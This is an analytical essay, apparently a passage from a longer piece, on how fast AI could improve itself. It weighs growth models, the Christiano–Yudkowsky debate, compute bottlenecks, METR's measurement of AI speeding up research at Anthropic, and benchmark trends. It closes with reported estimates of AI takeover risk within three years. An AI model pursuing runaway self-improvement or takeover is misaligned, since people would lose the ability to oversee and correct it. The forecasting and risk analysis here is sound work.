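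Practical delays would slow progress much sooner. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because AI systems need time to run experiments and train their successors. In the third case, the first four doublings take 22.5 months, and sixteen more at one a month bring the total to 38.5 months. With this delay, progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but AI still becomes a million times better in a little over three years, compared with twenty years at the original pace.

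### Ten years of progress in two

Suppose AI had been getting twice as good every year before it took over the research. In the third case, the next ten doublings take two years, so AI makes ten years of progress at the earlier rate in two. But no single step is large, because a system twice as good as the last one adds only one year of progress at the earlier rate, however quickly it arrives.

Larger gaps can still appear if developers release systems less often than they improve them, as Gloor argued about steep curves in general. In the third case, AI is 6 times its starting level after 20 months and 12 times after 22. Suppose progress stops at 1,024 times the starting level, or ten doublings. A company that releases a system every two months will go from 12 to 1,024 in one release, putting the new system a little over six years ahead of the old trend. If the ceiling were twenty doublings,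 the same release would be about sixteen years ahead, a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standards.

How big the jump looks therefore depends on both where progress stops and when the releases happen. The company itself would have seen progress speeding up for well over a year.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes from his essay, he accepts that AI research by AI will lead to runaway growth. But he expects AI to accelerate the research slightly, then significantly, and only then radically, so he sees no reason for a discontinuity.

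In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. If people take a year to double AI's capability, he sees no reason why AI should overtake them only once it can double it in ten seconds. Similarly, he would expect human culture to have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. He guessed that after AI overtakes researchers, it would take about a year to double its impact, rather than weeks. He also gave an example in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. This matches the third case, so he and Yudkowsky agree that the loop can explode.

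The model supports Christiano here if AI and people can share the work. Suppose people put in a constant effort that would double AI capability every year on its own, AI's contribution adds to theirs, and a = 1 and b = 0, as in Bostrom's explosive example. AI then takes about two and a half years to go from doing a tenth as much research as people to doing as much as they do, and one more year to reach the point where the model's AI capability becomes infinite. So the mediocre stage lasts for years even under assumptions that strongly favour an explosion, although the final growth is extremely fast.

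For AI to double every ten seconds in this example, it would have to do about three million times as much research as people. The loop is still slow while AI contributes little, so AI can't go straight from doing less research than people to doing that much unless something else causes a jump.

Yudkowsky replies that "before" could mean five days before instead of five years. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to building AI, which is hardly any time on an evolutionary timescale. By analogy, he expects AI to be mediocre at self-improvement perhaps a month before it is great at it. He also asks when exactly in prehistory human intelligence was as fast as evolution.

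The analogy requires AI's self-improvement to be much faster than human research from the start, as cultural change was much faster than genetic change. This could happen if a new design went from useless to useful in a few weeks, as Soares expects some designs to do. That rapid rise in usefulness would then cause the jump, and the feedback loop would make it bigger.

The assumption that people and AI can share the work is also questionable. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except the editors who approve scientific papers. Christiano answered that his claim was about the field's overall output, including any bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper held back the whole process. Such a gatekeeper would limit AI research just as the last human task limits any partly automated job.

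Astral Codex Ten doubts that an AI must be able to do either all AI research or none of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for certain problems, so some levels of intelligence must be enough for part of the research but not all of it.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky also compares the loop to a nuclear pile, as he and Soares do with human brains. A pile's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He points out that a pile with k = 0.999 behaves very differently from one with k = 1.001. If each pile starts with a million neutrons and none are added from outside, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 and the second about 22 billion. Similarly, a small improvement might let an AI that would have run out of ideas keep improving itself indefinitely.

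How quickly this matters depends on how long each generation lasts. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in 693 generations, which takes less than a tenth of a second if each generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. With the same k for AI research, the doubling time would be 58 years if a generation took a month, and less than twelve hours if it took a minute.

The Chicago pile had k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down after 28 minutes. According to Yudkowsky, the growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Waiting for experiments and training runs to finish could slow the feedback loop in AI research in a similar way.

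The growth model also has a threshold, where a equals b, but crossing it slightly changes little for a long time. If the first doubling takes a year, the hundredth takes about 12.9 months when a is 0.001 below b and about 11.2 months when a is 0.001 above it. In the second case, the model reaches infinity only after more than 1,400 years. Yudkowsky is right that growth eventually differs completely on the two sides of the threshold. But an abrupt change within a few months would require AI to go well past the threshold or have a very short research cycle.

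A nuclear pile below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction still multiplies neutrons from an outside source, so physicists can tell when the threshold is near. An AI that can't yet sustain its own improvement could multiply human research in the same way. This fits Christiano's view that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, though the multiplier rises very steeply just before the threshold.

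Astral Codex Ten questions whether the comparison works. Neutrons escape from a pile, but an AI doesn't lose the intelligence it has gained, so any AI that can keep finding improvements is "critical" in some sense. In the post's example, Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equivalent computer that he can edit, becomes immortal, and spends his time studying how to make himself smarter. Suppose he needs a year to gain one IQ point. The second point may take longer, because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. These are the effects that b and a measure, and the example has no natural point at which his progress would suddenly speed up.

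Christiano thinks the distinction between AIs that fizzle out and AIs that keep going is basically the same as the universality threshold. If so, the evidence for the threshold has to come from somewhere other than the feedback loop.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made one of the most detailed cases against the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and focuses on the explosion's assumptions about growth. He argues against the very strong claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim so implausible at the outset that it needs extraordinary evidence, which he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom do not provide.

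Chalmers's evidence for proportionate gains was that Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

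His main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in America in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

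Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. b represents them, and the second and third cases both explode with b = 1. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth, including one by Tom Davidson, already account for them. He also says they may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". AI could therefore make ten or twenty years' progress very quickly even if he is right about progress far beyond that.

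His example of computer chips even supports the possibility of an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving steadily rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times over the same period. In the growth model, steady progress under these conditions means a is about five times b. Chips became harder to improve, but far too slowly to stop a loop in which research effort grew as fast as chips improved.

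Thorstad uses the 18-fold rise against Bostrom, who had assumed that effort stayed roughly constant while AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months. Thorstad is right that this assumption was false, but he goes too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of chips was rising. Although the effort needed to double the number of transistors rose 18-fold, the effort needed to add a fixed number of them, which is closer to Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance, fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

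Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the loop. Better hardware, for example, needs mines, factories and power stations, which AI can't make thousands of times as efficient overnight. These delays are a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes a few years. They also matter less for software improvements, although software research still needs computing power for its experiments.

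The most damaging objection to Bostrom's argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

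Part of this contrast comes from the scales. A chess program that gains 400 rating points multiplies its expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. The loop depends on how much more research a better AI can do. If R grows in proportion to A^s instead of A, each doubling takes 2^(b − sa) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if s × a is greater than b. If a were five times b, as it was for chips, progress would accelerate if each doubling of A increased the AI's research effort by more than about 15%. If a were only slightly greater than b, research effort would have to grow almost as fast as A. We can't tell from scores in chess or weather prediction which of these cases is closer to the truth for AI research.

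## Measuring the feedback loop

AI Impacts wanted quantitative models that suggested very fast growth, or some other good reason to expect a fast and persistent feedback loop. Since 2018, researchers have built several models of the loop and tried to measure the models' most important parameters. In 2026, an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

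### Returns to research

In the growth model, a is the benefit of extra research effort and b is the rate at which improvements get harder. Researchers often combine the two into one number, r = a/b. If research effort grows steadily, AI doubles r times for every doubling of effort. A loop that AI runs alone speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Ege Erdil and colleagues did this in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Erdil's team found r could be above 1 for AI, but that their evidence was imperfect and varied by type of software.

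These estimates depend so heavily on what counts as research effort that the same history can imply either an explosion or a slowdown. Suppose that each year the efficiency of AI software doubles 1.5 times, the number of researchers doubles once, and the computing power for their experiments doubles twice. If only researchers count, r is 1.5 and the loop accelerates. If researchers and computing power matter equally, total effort also doubles 1.5 times a year, so r is only 1. If AI then multiplies the researchers but not the computing power, each doubling of researchers adds only half a doubling of effort, and the loop behaves as if r were 0.5.

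### Experiments as a bottleneck

The main argument against a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. The usual reply is that more thinking can replace some testing, because researchers can design experiments better, run only the most promising ones and learn more from small ones.

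Economists would describe this as a dispute about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. At σ = 0, a company keeps the same computing power per researcher. At σ = 1 it uses twice as much per researcher, and at σ = 2 four times as much. The table shows how total research effort changes when the number of researchers rises and computing power stays fixed, if the two start with equal weight.

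| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

Whitfill and Wu apply this to a loop in which AI can fully replace human researchers but the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the loop explodes whenever a exceeds b. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative b fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

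The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the leading models as those models grow. The models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ = −0.10 from the same data. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra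 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. On that assumption, a company can run the same number of large experiments every year, so the data can hardly show how the company responds when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate uses better data, but it changed more than it should have when they accounted for model size.

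The bottleneck would also ease if AI became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume this skill stays constant. A company that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But small experiments can miss the value of ideas like the Transformer, whose benefits grow with scale.

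### Models of a takeoff

Larger models, such as Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), combine research effort, computing power and automation. Both divide AI research into many tasks, simulate AI taking over more of them as it improves, and calculate how much this speeds up the research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, emphasizes research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model's three stages, AI takes over all of a company's coding, then becomes as good as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without people. Better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Very fast takeoffs therefore usually require AI's research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Some runs of the model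 reach superintelligence within months of full automation, while in others the feedback loop stalls until the company gets more chips.

With the settings that the forecaster Eli Lifland chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might also speed up chip design and production. Many of the settings are guesses. Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, trusts it less for takeoff speed than for dates.

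In the simplified model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the date at which AI does 99% of AI research depends mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder and how quickly automation spreads. The other settings have modest effects. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

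*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways progress can add to AI's research work: the same chips can do more research, and AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. In this model, research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so extra AI labour helps less and less while some tasks still need people. The model leaves out limits on computing power, so it can't settle the dispute about experiments.

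### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the best evidence so far about a real feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

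METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its main public evidence is an index combining many tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

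A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend, which is far too little to count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standards. How abrupt the change looks also depends on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. With the unreleased models included, the change looks more like a steeper slope.

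METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with an earlier acceleration, are not an obvious alternative explanation, because developers were already using them for much of METR's baseline period. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

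Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal to the dispute about computing power, but the public cannot verify it.

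### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, tripling the rate of software progress without more experiments requires nine times as much research labour (3²). Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees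 informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

The same reasoning limits how severe the computing bottleneck can be. At σ = 0.5 in the table, no number of extra researchers could double research effort, so they could not have tripled software progress. But at the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, software would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast. Four times as much labour would achieve this even at σ = 0.5. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against a severe bottleneck, but its lower figures are consistent with one.

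In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given this a less than 4% chance of happening by November. All of its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to do all AI research by some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The group's model did so badly on the early part of the feedback loop that it deserves less trust on the later part, for which nobody has data.

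### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the twofold threshold.

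In a filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The definition covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet the threshold based on a forecast alone, which would not confirm METR's estimate of how much AI has already contributed.

### Experiments with developers

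Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than a company's test scores, but they have lagged behind the technology. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025. For programmers who had also taken part in the first, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, and the interval also included zero.

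These figures are probably too low. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when programmers ran several AI agents at once.

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. But it measured something close to what matters for the feedback loop, which is how much more research people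 can do when the AI improves.

Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI agents raised coding productivity more than software output. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes more often.

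### Has the evidence met AI Impacts' conditions?

Even a large speed-up doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first step look much stronger than he had believed, and the third a little stronger. The second is still doubtful, because a shortage of computing power might not begin to matter until labour has grown further. He concludes that an accelerating loop "could go either way".

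One year of data can't show whether the feedback loop is fading or heading for an explosion. Suppose AI used to double in ability every 12 months and now takes 6. If the loop is fading, and each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, the first two take 12.9 months together. If it is heading for an explosion, and each takes 13% less time than the one before, the first two take 11.2 months. The difference is less than two months, which is much too small to detect with estimates as uncertain as METR's.

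AI Impacts' condition about quantitative models is therefore partly met. Several models now produce very fast growth from plausible settings, which was not the case in 2018, but other plausible settings produce growth that fizzles out. The condition about a fast and persistent loop is half met at best. There is now good reason to think AI already speeds up AI research considerably, but little direct evidence on whether the acceleration will last once human researchers and growing chip supplies no longer contribute to it.

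Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop does not accelerate. At three times the old pace, AI would need five years to get ten years ahead of its earlier trend, which would be much faster growth rather than a jump.

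## Bets, capability trends and surveys

Forecasts are another way to compare the two sides, but only where the sides made different predictions about something that has since happened. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 conversation looking for predictions they disagreed on and found very few.

### What each side predicted

Christiano was willing to bet on almost any quantity. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually and have a large effect on programming well before any takeoff. He also expected AI to take years, though not decades, to get from the level of a typical high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. He guessed that sales of coding models such as Codex would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies less than $320 million after five years. Coding assistants did improve step by step,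 but they now earn billions, so his revenue guess was far too low.

Yudkowsky mostly declined to predict what would happen before takeoff, saying he did not know much about that period. His one general forecast was that AI would need less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it. Christiano also expected this time to shrink, so the roughly four years that AI took in mathematics fit both views.

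This annoyed Christiano, because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had surprised gradualists. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can name the next surprise. He could not have said in 2015 that Go would break its trend, and he had not disagreed with forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. That is a fair answer about any one trend, but not about a collection of them, because somebody who expects more breaks than a gradualist does can bet on how many of six benchmarks will rise faster than expected. Cotra, who had joined the conversation, suggested roughly this kind of bet, but they never agreed on terms.

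Two of their other disagreements can be roughly scored. Yudkowsky said that observers should begin to lean weakly towards Christiano's picture if spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Yudkowsky also thought that GPT-3's successors would need a major change of architecture before they seemed to understand what was going on, while Christiano thought more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. Reasoning models look more like what Christiano expected, since the best-known change was in how developers train them. But the leading companies no longer publish their full designs, so this second disagreement is hard to settle.

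### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the terms. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

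Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

The result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to shift less, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

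He also wrote down in advance how he would react. A gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies that he thought a gold medal was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't. His estimate would rise less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Around that time, he gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff that is fast by his own doubling test, and only 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines.

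Even so, the bet is weak evidence about jumps. Christiano pointed out that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would not contradict his view of progress in crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The coach Evan Chen rated the difficulty of those five at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Two months earlier, Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI saw the gold medals as progress mainly in reliability.

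Christiano's forecast was too slow, but people can be badly wrong about a smooth trend, and AI's best Olympiad scores rose steadily.

### Task length

Judging the size of a jump requires a measure that also covers earlier progress. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unsupervised.

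According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows a similar acceleration.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Lead over the old trend after a year |
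|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 10–11 months |

These are changes in the rate of progress, and they may not last. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 129 days would make it sevenfold) and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that share can't keep growing for long.

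Individual models have also run ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its list two months later, had one of about 12 hours. That increase is 1.26 doublings, or almost nine months of progress at the old rate. Since only two months had passed, the jump was equal to about seven months of extra progress at the old rate, or a little over three months at the faster one. The old trend implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts they had made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

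None of this is near AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, which is ten years of progress at once. At one doubling every seven months, ten years is 17 doublings. That would take a model from five-hour tasks straight to tasks that need about 360 years of one person's work. A much smaller jump would alarm everyone, so a more useful test is whether any model stands clearly apart from the rest.

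METR's test can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks as illegitimate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

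The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the doubling time too.

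Long horizons on tidy tasks may also overstate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real research work would be roughly two to three years behind the chart. Naam says the gap is growing. A break in the benchmark trend therefore need not mean an equal break in usefulness.

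### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest recent case for a gradualist to explain. It consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Even 70.3% is a very large rise, but nobody can convert it into years of progress because the test had no earlier trend.

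A percentage score also exaggerates how sudden an improvement is. Suppose a model's score starts at 1% and its odds of solving a puzzle (successes divided by failures) double every month. The score is then 4% after two months, 14% after four, 39% after six and 72% after eight. Steady improvement could have produced almost the whole rise. Showing a jump would require a single model that gained most of that rise over its predecessor on the same setup.

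New benchmarks tend to look like this because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. The scores start near zero and don't show the years of improvement that brought models close to their first success. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

Old benchmarks can also mislead in the other direction, by making progress look smoother than it is. Once a benchmark becomes famous, many teams compete to raise the top score by a point or two, and their small gains form a smooth curve even if the underlying ability improves in jumps. Gradualists can reply that developers compete just as hard on general usefulness, so the same pressure should smooth the approach to human-level AI. This reply holds only to the extent that developers can tell which systems are more useful.

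Companies' release decisions also distort the curve. In a 2025 statement that Redwood Research quotes, OpenAI said it would not release a model with gold-medal ability for many months. If horizons double every 129 days, a six-month delay means that a company's best internal model has a horizon 2.7 times as long as its best public model's. If the company then stopped delaying releases, public capabilities would jump by six months of progress without any change in its research.

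### AlphaZero

AI Impacts left only one of the arguments unassessed. It had heard that AlphaZero was a jump, at least in how well one system could play several games, but had not investigated the claim. If the claim is true, similar technologies might be unusually prone to jumps.

To settle whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity in general game playing, someone would have to plot how well the best single system played a fixed set of games over the years and see how far AlphaZero was above the trend. Earlier programs could play many games, but they were much weaker than specialist programs and few people worked on them. A large jump would therefore resemble the other jumps in measures that few people were trying to improve.

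The data are better for Go alone. In 2021 Christiano estimated the jump from results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. At least two of those 11 years came from using more hardware during play, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating gaps. Christiano's final guess was a jump of about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump and twice what he had first told Yudkowsky.

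### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has also helped survey researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. The surveys included a question about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, when 352 people took part, 12% of those who saw the question said the argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% said likely, 21% about an even chance, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, and the median answer was "about even chance".

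Another survey question addresses suddenness more directly. Researchers estimated the chance that progress would become about ten times faster after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate in 2022 was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

Neither question separates the two sides very well, because Christiano also expects the feedback loop to run away, and a tenfold speed-up can build gradually. Only about a fifth of the researchers invited to each survey replied, and they did so before AI contributed much to AI research.

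### Whether the disputed period has begun

Some people object that all this evidence comes too early, because the dispute was about what happens as AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, and world output is still growing at its usual rate. Others think takeoff has started unevenly, with programming and mathematics first. In either case, if superintelligence arrived soon, it would arrive before AI had transformed the world, which is roughly what Christiano meant by a fast takeoff.

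Christiano now thinks superintelligence may arrive very soon. In a November 2026 interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that it arrives within a year unless developers slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That month he also told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

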